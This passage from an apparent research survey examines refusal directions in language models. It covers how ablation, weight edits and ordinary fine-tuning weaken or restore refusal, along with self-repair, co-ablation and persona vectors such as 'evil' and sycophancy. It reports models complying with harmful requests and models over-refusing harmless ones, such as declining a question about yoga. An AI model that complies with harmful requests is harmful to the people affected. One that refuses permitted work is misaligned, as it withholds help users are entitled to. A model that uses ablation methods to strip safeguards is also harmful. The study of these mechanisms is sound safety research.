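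Recognition of harm and refusal are only partly separate, and the degree of separation depends on depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and close to perpendicular in the late layers, with the same pattern in five model families. The risk that a "refusal direction" partly measures recognition of harm is therefore greatest in the middle layers. The gap also shows in behaviour. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

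Recognising harm is closer to a belief, and the value lies in the link from that recognition to the choice. Laubrock's intact probes therefore correspond to the belief, and the readout that training changed to the value. Factual judgments are a good stand-in for studying how training builds, breaks or redirects such a link. The chat messages show that a link trained on one kind of case can push the wrong way on another, and this probably holds for values too.

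Judgments about truth and authorship are a poor stand-in for values. A wrong answer about authorship is a misreading because authorship is a matter of fact. A model that represents a request as dangerous and helps anyway need not have misread anything, since it may be more disposed to help than to refuse. An authorship judgment also matters only when someone asks for it, whereas a value should affect many choices that nobody asks the model about.

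Moral judgment is an intermediate case, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed it through the training of OLMo-3. Three directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. Probes for moral content scored 100% throughout. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the base model. Ablating it stopped the model from refusing but barely changed its accuracy on moral judgments (0.73 against 0.75).

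Reblitz-Richardson then copied moral content between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3. Copying more of it transferred more of the moral judgment, up to 66% of the full effect, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter, roughly what the harm direction alone could transfer. The sample was too small to establish the size of that difference, and OLMo-3 seldom refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusals drew on moral content about as broadly as moral judgments did, and ablating refusal lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%.

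## Refusal after three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found this in retrained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models, and also tried two safeguards. They tracked each model's refusal direction as well as its answers, so we can apply both criteria to the same models.

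### The safeguards and the measurements

In each round they trained a model on 5,000 examples of one task (code, German summaries or science questions). They used LoRA, a method that trains small additional weight matrices, and merged these into the model before the next round. Both safeguards used the same 500 extra examples, mixed into the data for every round. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that look like attacks, paired with helpful answers. They kept only requests that the original model handled correctly.

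The first safeguard, replay, trains the model to give the supplied answers. The second, output matching, ignores whether an answer is right. It penalises any difference between the scores that the model gives to possible next words and the scores that the original model gave. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\,\text{mean}\!\left[(\mathbf{s}_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{s}_{\text{original}})^2\right],$$

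where the first two terms are ordinary next-word losses on the task and on the extra examples, and $\mathbf{s}$ holds the scores on the extra examples. Replay sets $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, and output matching does the reverse. Plain fine-tuning sets both to 0, and a combined condition sets both to 1.

The measurements build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found one direction in each of 13 chat models that seemed to control refusal. Removing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

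Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the cosine similarity between each model's current direction and the original one, and ablated the current direction on 60 harmful requests they had not used to find it. They also counted harmful answers to 240 other harmful requests (harmful compliance) and refusals of 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The table gives averages over the three task orders in which every condition was run, so Llama's harmful compliance after plain fine-tuning is 38.3% here, compared with 33.5% over all six orders.

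| | Cosine with original direction | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusals removed by ablation | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | |
| Original | 1 | 72% | 42% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 15% | −29% | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Replay | 0.718 | 99% | 19% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Output matching | 0.976 | 70% | 32% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
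| Both safeguards | 0.960 | 94% | 30% | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | |
| Original | 1 | 97% | 69% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.891 | 64% | 65% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 0.827 | 100% | 6% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Output matching | 0.995 | 98% | 71% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both safeguards | 0.992 | 95% | 54% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The refusal rate on harmful requests and the rate of harmful compliance come from different requests and different automated judges, so they do not add up to 100%.

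### Staying close to the original model

On Mistral, output matching kept the direction within 13° of the original, and harmful compliance was 46.7%, near the original 52.1%. Replay turned the direction by 44° but cut harmful compliance to 1.0%. Choosing between these two models by cosine similarity to the original direction would therefore favor the one that answers almost 47 times as many harmful requests.

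This is consistent with the representational criterion. Output matching preserved the original Mistral's weak disposition to refuse, including its faults, while replay replaced it with a much stronger one. On Mistral, the two criteria roughly agree about which model still has the old disposition. At best, the cosine measures how little a model has changed, not how safe it is. Holding the refusal direction fixed during training does not necessarily make a model safe either, since Mistral's harmful compliance was lowest where the direction had turned furthest.

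A low cosine is harder to interpret. Plain fine-tuning turned Mistral's direction by 43°, almost as far as replay did, but raised harmful compliance to 69.6%. Because the cosine measures only how far a direction has turned, two directions that are 43° and 44° from the original could nearly coincide or be 87° apart.

Under plain fine-tuning, the effect of each round also depended on the rounds before it. Training on science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance only from 5.8% to 10.4% when it came first, but harmful compliance averaged 47.7% when science questions came last. In one order, Mistral's harmful compliance rose to 72.9% after two rounds, then fell to 57.9% after a third round on code. A disposition can therefore weaken and partly return without further safety training, and a test result after one round is a poor predictor of the result after the next.

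### Refusals that survive ablation

Llama after replay is the clearest case of a model keeping its behaviour while its internals changed. It refused all 60 harmful requests, and its harmful compliance was lower than the original model's. Yet ablating its current refusal direction removed only 6% of refusals, compared with 69% in the original. Ablation already removed only 3% after the first round, so the change happened early. The result was stable across three random seeds. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker version of the same contrast, with ablation removing 15% of refusals after replay and 59% after output matching.

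Something in the replay-trained Llama still produces refusals, but this experiment does not identify it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that a different direction or a different layer could be responsible. Their ablation removed the direction at every layer, so the same vector could not be causing refusals from a later layer, but a different vector could be.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado may have missed the most effective direction because they fixed the layer and token position in advance and used the same ones for every version of a model. That makes the cosines comparable, but an ablation test works best with a fresh search in each model. Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions, then choose the one that best controls refusal with the fewest side effects. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs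 Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can move the layer and token position at which such a search finds the direction. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data, the original model's direction was still useful at the new layer, where adding it cut the success of one automated attack by 87%.

The effect of ablating a refusal direction also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven refusal directions, each from a different kind of prompt, such as hate speech, requests for help with crimes, or questions too vague to answer. In Llama-3-8B, ablating any one of them removed between 14% and 39% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts. A single direction computed from all eleven kinds removed 69.5%. A small ablation effect may therefore mean that the prompts picked out only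 part of what drives refusal. Prompt choice alone cannot explain the small effect in Llama, because the same prompts gave a direction with a large effect in the original model. But after replay, those prompts may no longer pick out the main direction.

The wording of the replayed refusals may have contributed. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the first word of a refusal. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to word $k$, and $\mathbf{e}_k$ is that word's output vector, then training on a refusal that opens with word $r$ pushes the final activation along

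$$\mathbf{e}_r-\sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{e}_k .$$

If every refusal opens with the same word, the first term is the same for every prompt and the pushes tend to line up, while varied openings spread them out. Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, an effective number of directions. For the opening words, the stable rank is $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals begin with the same word and 16 if sixteen opening words are equally common. Labunets then fine-tuned a model with about one billion weights to refuse chemistry questions. When the openings were more varied, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals.

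The refusals replayed to Llama came from a public dataset, not from Llama itself, so they may have opened differently from its own. But the model with both safeguards was trained on the same replay data, and ablation still removed 54% of its refusals. Wording alone therefore doesn't explain why the old direction lost its effect under replay. Output matching seems to have kept the old mechanism in use.

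### One refusal direction or several

The question of what the ablation missed is part of a wider dispute about whether refusal has a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises one challenge, from Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones in which any direction could control refusal. A cone contains every positive mixture of a few basic directions.

Joad and colleagues found that their eleven directions in Gemma-2-9B differed considerably, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6, yet adding any of them made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The main difference was in how it refused. A direction computed from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while one computed from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human. Similarly, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports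 that adding the direction for knowledge-based refusals made a model more likely to cite its ignorance, while adding the one for safety-based refusals made it more likely to cite safety. A count of refusals does not capture these differences, although the reason for refusing is arguably part of a direction's causal role.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a researcher needs in order to control refusal. If the rows of $V$ are $k$ independent directions, ablating all of them at once means

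$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-V^{\top}(VV^{\top})^{-1}V\,\mathbf{h},$$

which removes everything that lies in the space they span. With $k=1$ this is ordinary ablation. A behaviour has dimensionality $k$ if control improves up to $k$ directions and hardly improves after that, both for adding directions and for removing them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, though several distinct directions worked about equally well. When an instruction told the models to refuse everything, even five directions could not reliably control refusal.

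These results can be reconciled, because one direction can be enough to control refusal even if refusal involves many. But if it does involve many, the cosine between two directions is a weaker test of whether a feature has survived. Joad and colleagues found directions in a single, unchanged model that were further apart than Llama's directions before and after replay (cosine 0.827). The comparison is loose, because they used different kinds of prompts to find their directions, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same prompts each time. Still, a cosine of about 0.8 is not good evidence that the original feature is gone.

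The ablation result has a similar problem. If a model has several routes to refusal, blocking one may have little effect, even if that route normally produces most refusals. Joad and colleagues cite a study that found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Refusal can also recover after an edit to a model's weights. In the original experiments, Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B's weights so that it could no longer write to the direction. The edited model answered 22.6% of harmful test requests with its default system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and 79.9% without it. The prompt could evidently sustain many refusals without the direction.

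### A similar direction and fewer refusals

After plain fine-tuning, Llama's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.891 with the original, and ablating it still removed 65% of refusals, close to the original 69%. The refusal mechanism looks largely intact on both measures, but the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97% to 64%, and its harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 38.3%.

The ablation figure doesn't show this because it is a ratio. In the original model, ablation lowers the refusal rate from 97% to about 30%, a drop of 67 percentage points. After plain fine-tuning, it lowers the rate from 64% to about 22%, a drop of only 42 points. The direction accounts for much the same share of refusals as before, but there are fewer refusals. The ratio can be very misleading when refusals are rare. After plain fine-tuning, Mistral refused only 15% of harmful requests, and ablation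 increased its refusals by 29%, which is about four percentage points, or two or three requests out of 60.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the loss of refusals through the layers of a similar model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, and harmful compliance rose from 0% to 59.6%. To compare refusal with compliance at each layer, they decoded the layer's state as if it were the final one and subtracted the highest score for a compliance word from the highest score for a refusal word. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

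They also copied states from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. Copying this state would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had occurred, because the model computes its next word almost directly from it. Copying states from earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative. The later layers still tended toward compliance when given a state from before fine-tuning, although they could also read the altered states of other tokens.

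Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without any change to the weights, so some of the machinery for refusing was still usable. In a version with much less safety training, it cut compliance only from 85.7% to 34.9%. However, a model that starts to refuse may still comply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples and examined 32 requests for which the model's probability of opening with a refusal was above 0.9. The model went on to write harmful content for 22 of them. Tests that measure only the first word, including Guo and colleagues' margin, can therefore overstate how much of the disposition to refuse remains.

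Three models could also still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after Tian and colleagues fine-tuned each on 300 harmful examples. The models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test, but newly trained probes on their late layers still separated the two kinds of request with an AUC above 0.97. This is weak evidence that any value remains, because *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that base models with no safety training separate such prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions.

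Llama's refusal disposition is therefore weaker after ordinary fine-tuning, but still present. It looks nearly unchanged by the representational criterion. The causal-role criterion describes it better, provided that we measure how large the refusal direction's effect is as well as what share of the remaining refusals it accounts for.

### Refusing too much

The causal-role criterion also requires that the same kinds of situation produce the state. Replay failed this test on Mistral, whose refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. On Llama that rate could not rise much because it was already 72.4%, but on a second set of 250 harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Calling this "role kept" would be a mistake because Llama, while still refusing harmful requests, also refused many harmless ones that it used to answer.

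Plain fine-tuning narrowed the role of refusal. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which most users would welcome. The drop in refusals was therefore partly a loss of excessive caution, but Llama also complied with more harmful requests.

A model can refuse more because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become readier to refuse everything. The d-prime measure from the authorship tests can help to separate these. For yes-or-no decisions, with $H$ the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ the share of harmless ones refused,

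$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right].$$

As before, $d'$ measures discrimination, while a lower threshold $c$ means a readier refusal.

| | Discrimination ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral, replay | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama, original | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 1.6 | 0.4 |

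Replay hardly improved Mistral's discrimination but made it much readier to refuse. Plain fine-tuning moved Llama's threshold by a similar amount in the other direction without making its discrimination worse, but it worsened both the threshold and discrimination on Mistral. These figures are rough because there were only 60 harmful requests and $d'$ becomes unstable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. It cannot be calculated for Llama after replay because the model refused every harmful request.

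A lower refusal threshold could reflect a change of belief, if the model now represents harmless requests as dangerous, or a change of value, if it represents them as harmless and refuses anyway. Comparing how strongly the model internally represents harm in the harmless requests before and after replay would help distinguish the two.

How far refusal widens depends partly on developers' choices. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave Mistral equal numbers of harmful and harmless replay examples, instead of 350 harmful and 150 harmless, its refusal of harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points and its harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points. They tried this in only two task orders, but the result suggests that replay examples help set the boundaries of a disposition as well as preserve it.

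It is uncertain whether any internal state in the replay-trained Llama still plays the old role for harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated directions but did not add them to see whether refusals rose by the same amount as before, which the causal-role criterion also requires. The most useful next test would search the replay-trained model's layers and token positions for a direction that controls refusal, then ablate several candidates together. If one new direction worked as well as the old one had, Llama would resemble Lewis's Martian. If only a large set of directions worked, it would be less clear that any one state had taken over the role. The experiment covered three rounds and models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so the answer could also differ in larger models or after more rounds.

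## Refusal that returns although its direction stays suppressed

In the replay-trained Llama, refusal persisted, but ablating the refusal direction hardly reduced it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied a case in which refusal disappeared and then came back. They edited the weights of five openly available chat models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, to suppress refusal. They then trained the edited models further, either by fine-tuning on 262,144 general instruction examples, of which they estimate about 0.1% (roughly 260) were refusals, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also repeated both kinds of training after a separate edit that shortened the models' answers.

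| Average over five models | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Length of answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 0.06 | 60.7 |
| After the edit and supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 68.6 |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 0.07 | 59.4 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning restored 69% of each model's lost refusal. The edit cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 0.98 to 0.04, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.45. SOLAR-10.7B's rate fell from 0.60 to 0.04 and then rose to 0.62. SOLAR and Qwen3-14B regained the most. The edit was gentler in those two than in the three Llama models, so it may have left more of the old mechanism for training to strengthen. Unedited models given the same fine-tuning had a mean refusal rate of 0.94, so the edit still had an effect after fine-tuning.

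Reinforcement learning hardly restored refusal. The reward model scored harmful answers low, which favours refusing, but the training supplied no written refusals to imitate. A model that almost never refuses also produces few refusals for the reward model to score highly. However, this training used different data, fewer than half as many steps and a learning rate a tenth as large, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves such edits.

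Glass and colleagues think that a behaviour returns when the training data oppose the edit. Answer length fits this on average, since the fine-tuning data contained few examples that directly opposed short answers and only about a quarter of the lost length came back. However, the Llama models' answers stayed as short or became shorter, while SOLAR's returned to their original length. SOLAR regained both behaviours, which suggests that the model matters as well as the data. A better test would vary the share of refusals in the data and hold everything else fixed.

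### How little of the edit came undone

Supervised fine-tuning restored only about 1% of the strength that the edit had removed from the weights along the refusal direction. Across 20 runs covering both behaviours and both kinds of training, the recovery of behaviour and the reversal of the edit were not significantly correlated (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

The correlation is weak evidence by itself, since 20 runs with an r of 0.23 are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.61. The size of the reversal is more informative, because no run regained more than 2% of the removed strength, even where refusal came back completely. Glass and colleagues infer that training restored refusal without reversing the edit.

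The measurement doesn't fully support that inference, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect if it responds to the right inputs. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the weights that determine how strongly a layer writes along the refusal direction, so that an input $\mathbf{z}$ produces $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}$. Suppose $\mathbf{w}$ originally has length 1, harmful and harmless requests differ by a vector $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ of length 1, and the cosine between $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is 0.05. Harmful requests then produce an output 0.05 higher than harmless ones. If the edit sets $\mathbf{w}$ to zero and training then adds a vector of length 0.01 pointing exactly along $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, the difference is 0.01. That is a fifth of the original effect from weights with 1% of the original length, and dozens of layers could each contribute.

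In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, training changed the weights about 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along random directions. Where Glass and colleagues could compare this change with the original pattern of weights, the two were almost perpendicular (mean cosine 0.071). The old direction might therefore be active again, but in response to different inputs.

Glass and colleagues did not trace the new pathway or test whether the old direction still mediates refusal, though they suspect it does not. A researcher could test this by measuring the old direction's strength on harmful and harmless requests in the original, edited and fine-tuned models, then ablating it in the fine-tuned model. If refusals fell sharply, the old direction would be mediating refusal again. If they did not, the researcher could search the fine-tuned model for a new direction and test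 it by adding and removing it. Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the edited one, layer by layer, would show at which layers the difference in refusal arises.

### The old value, a second occupant or a look-alike

When refusal returns, the old value may have survived, a second feature may be filling the suppressed direction's causal role, or the model may have learned a new value that resembles the old one. Studies of other models suggest that each is possible.

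Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names in text, and then removed the half of its neurons that responded most strongly to place names. Its score for labelling names, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915. The concept had moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had already responded to similar words and that now represented a mixture of old and new concepts. Retraining had given the role of the removed neurons to others, partly by building on what those already represented.

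Models can also learn to refuse along new directions while the old ones stay suppressed. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models to refuse with the refusal directions found so far switched off, and the models developed new, independent ones. They trained deliberately on 5,000 harmful requests, so the result shows that this can happen, but not whether a few hundred incidental refusals would cause it. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two methods for choosing which 1% of weights to edit shared only 3% to 6% of their choices, yet both edits made models refuse. Copies of the same network can therefore produce refusal in different ways, which is an example of multiple realizability.

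The speed of the return could be evidence that something survived. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 100 harmful examples, which raised the share of harmful test requests it answered from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten training passes over a single well-chosen refusal reduced this to 0%. One refusal cannot teach a model which of several hundred other requests are harmful, so the model must have kept that ability. The 260 refusals in Glass and colleagues' data probably also relied on an ability the model had kept. But recognising harm is not the value itself, and we would expect refusal to return quickly whether training revived the old route from recognition to refusal or created a new one.

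By the representational criterion, the edited models lost the value, and the small reversal of the edit is evidence that the original feature has not come back. If activations showed that the models were using the old direction again, the same kind of feature would have returned, but it would not have persisted throughout.

The case that the value is the same is stronger under the causal-role criterion, but incomplete. The models again refuse most harmful requests, but nobody has identified the state that produces the refusals. The tests also used only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless ones. The edited models refused only 6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, so almost nothing filled the role for a time, and at most a value of the same kind returned.

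Whether to call the returned refusal a look-alike depends on how much the old value contributed to its return. A researcher could repeat the fine-tuning without the 260 refusals. If refusal still returned, the data could not have taught it from scratch. They could also run the original fine-tuning on a model that had never had safety training. If that model learned to refuse just as often, there would be little reason to credit the old value. Without those results, the most plausible reading is that the models could still recognize harm and that training reconnected this ability to refusal in a way that is still unknown.

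### When another part takes over

Even the ablation test could mislead, because a second route to refusal can hide the role of the first. Suppose part A adds 1 to the score for refusing, and part B adds 1 only when A is missing. Removing A leaves the score at 1 because B replaces it, and removing B leaves it at 1 because A still works. Each part therefore looks irrelevant when removed alone, but removing both brings the score to 0.

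Language models show similar compensation without further training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, and later feed-forward layers did less to suppress the answer. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

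Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several families of models, even when they removed just one attention head. They compared what a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how far the score falls without it:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word and was sometimes larger than the direct contribution lost.

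Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before a model computes its next word, it divides the final activation by a measure of the activation's size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

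A more recent explanation is that the components that seem to take over were already active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They weakened these neurons' signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how 81 later components responded. For 68 of them, the response was roughly proportional to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal more strongly the stronger it was. Weakening the signal therefore also weakens the opposition to it, which looks like repair.

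Under the causal-role criterion, a spare that acts only after a failure is a second candidate for the same role, while a counterweight has a different role, opposing the first part. Measuring at several signal strengths can tell them apart, because a spare should do nothing until the signal falls far enough, whereas a counterweight responds to smaller drops too. Ahmad and colleagues tested one task, at a single answer word, so it is uncertain whether refusal works this way.

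### Removing several parts together

If parts of a network can cover for each other, researchers need to remove them together. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on GPT-2-small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the model can fill in "Mary" as the recipient. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Removing them lowers the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John", initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

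That excess is the sign of a backup, but testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2-small has only 144 heads, which already make 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead start from a known set of parts $S$ and ask how much more each other part $u$ matters once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{z}_{S}-\mathbf{z}_{S\cup\{u\}})-\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{z}_{\varnothing}-\mathbf{z}_{\{u\}}).$$

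Here $\mathbf{z}_A$ contains the model's scores for possible next words after removing the set $A$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the average size of a change in these scores. Growth is zero for an irrelevant part, which has no effect in either condition, but large for a dormant backup, which has no effect at first and a large one later. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring individual parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two.

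Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This result was specific to the heads removed, since the figure fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. When they removed the original three while holding the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the gap between the names shrank sharply, so the change in those heads caused the repair.

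Removing one component at a time can also miss components that each contribute part of an effect, even if none of them compensates when another is removed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, no single head's removal was enough to change the answer. Removing one head still reduced the score margin behind the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. A test of refusal should therefore record how much the score for refusing changes, as well as whether the model still refuses.

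The same kind of control matters for the replay-trained Llama. Stopping its refusals by ablating several candidate directions together would suggest a backup only if ablating unrelated directions of similar strength did not also stop them.

In Glass and colleagues' models, the edit cut refusal to 0.06 at once, so the models had no backup route strong enough to take over. Fine-tuning must have strengthened an existing route or built a new one. A researcher could identify the state that carries the returned refusals and add it to the edited model from before fine-tuning. If that model then refused harmful requests, the steps from that state to refusal had survived the edit. If it still did not refuse, fine-tuning had probably built those steps as well.

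## Character traits from early pretraining to the finished assistant

Refusal may return through a different internal mechanism, which is a problem for the view that a value is a single internal feature. The evidence from character traits supports that view much better. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four traits through nearly all the training of OLMo-3-7B, using copies of the model that its developers saved during training and released. The traits were evil (wanting to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (agreeing with people whether or not they are right), impolite and humorous. These traits are closer to values than a count of refusals is, but the experiment still measures a style of writing that a judge can score.

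### Finding a trait in a half-trained model

A persona direction, or persona vector, is a direction in activation space that tracks a character trait. Researchers usually find one by comparing an assistant's activations when it is told to show the trait with those when it is told to show the opposite. A half-trained model does not follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used its ability to continue a text. They described a character called Alex, who either wants to cause harm or has a strong conscience, then began a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

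GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. As with refusal, the direction is the difference between the average activations for the trait and for its opposite. To steer a model, they added

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+c\,\mu\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the activations in the model being steered. The strength $c$ is therefore a fraction of a typical activation, which makes it comparable between copies whose activations differ in size. They measured how much the average trait score rose on 20 new situations.

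They repeated this at 17 points in pretraining. Directions that worked appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, but they may have formed earlier, since the method works only on a model that already writes coherently. The timing varied by trait. The evil direction had reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

Directions from these early copies also steered the finished assistant, although later directions generally worked better. The effects were modest. In the fully pretrained model, steering with the evil direction raised the average evil score from about 2 to about 14. Still, it is remarkable that a direction from the first hundredth of pretraining has any effect after trillions more tokens and three stages of post-training.

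The early directions are not close to the final ones, however. The cosine between the first usable direction and the one from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73°, and the cosine rose steadily from there.

### Where post-training weakened the traits

OLMo-3's post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At each stage, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model by the same amount along a trait's direction and measured how much of the trait appeared in its text. A smaller effect means that the direction has less influence on the text, which is different from the trait appearing less often without steering.

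Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness, probably because the example answers were polite. The evil and sycophantic directions lost much of their effect during preference optimisation and only slightly more during the reinforcement learning that followed. Steering toward evil had a larger effect after supervised fine-tuning than before it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is easier to extract from an instruction-tuned model. But in their transfer test the directions all came from pretraining, so easier extraction can't explain why the effect differed between models in that test.

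Preference optimisation therefore affected these traits roughly as it affected toxic language in GPT-2. The feature was still usable but had less influence on the output.

Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, gave broadly similar results. Its earliest public copy dates from 1.4% of pretraining, and persona directions already worked there. They moved less afterwards than in OLMo-3, as expected from the later starting point, and post-training generally weakened them less. Evil, the trait that matters most to safety, was an exception. Evil directions from the first 13 trillion of about 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

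### When a cosine of 0.3 counts as the same

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions from pretraining rather than rebuilding them. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a trait's feature can last. But a cosine of 0.3 would normally suggest that the feature has changed. The direction counts as the same feature here because it still steers the same trait, which is a test of its causal role. The strongest case for the representational criterion therefore depends on the causal-role criterion to identify the feature.

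A defender of the representational criterion can argue that the feature may have moved gradually without being replaced, because neighbouring copies of the model had similar directions throughout. A cosine of 0.3 is also far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A stricter test would be to compare the early evil direction with the *final* directions for the other three traits. If those cosines were also around 0.3, the overlap might reflect something general about how the model represents characters.

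One could also test the overlap directly. Scaled to length one, an early direction with a cosine of 0.3 splits into two parts,

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{early}} = 0.3\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{final}} + 0.95\,\mathbf{u},$$

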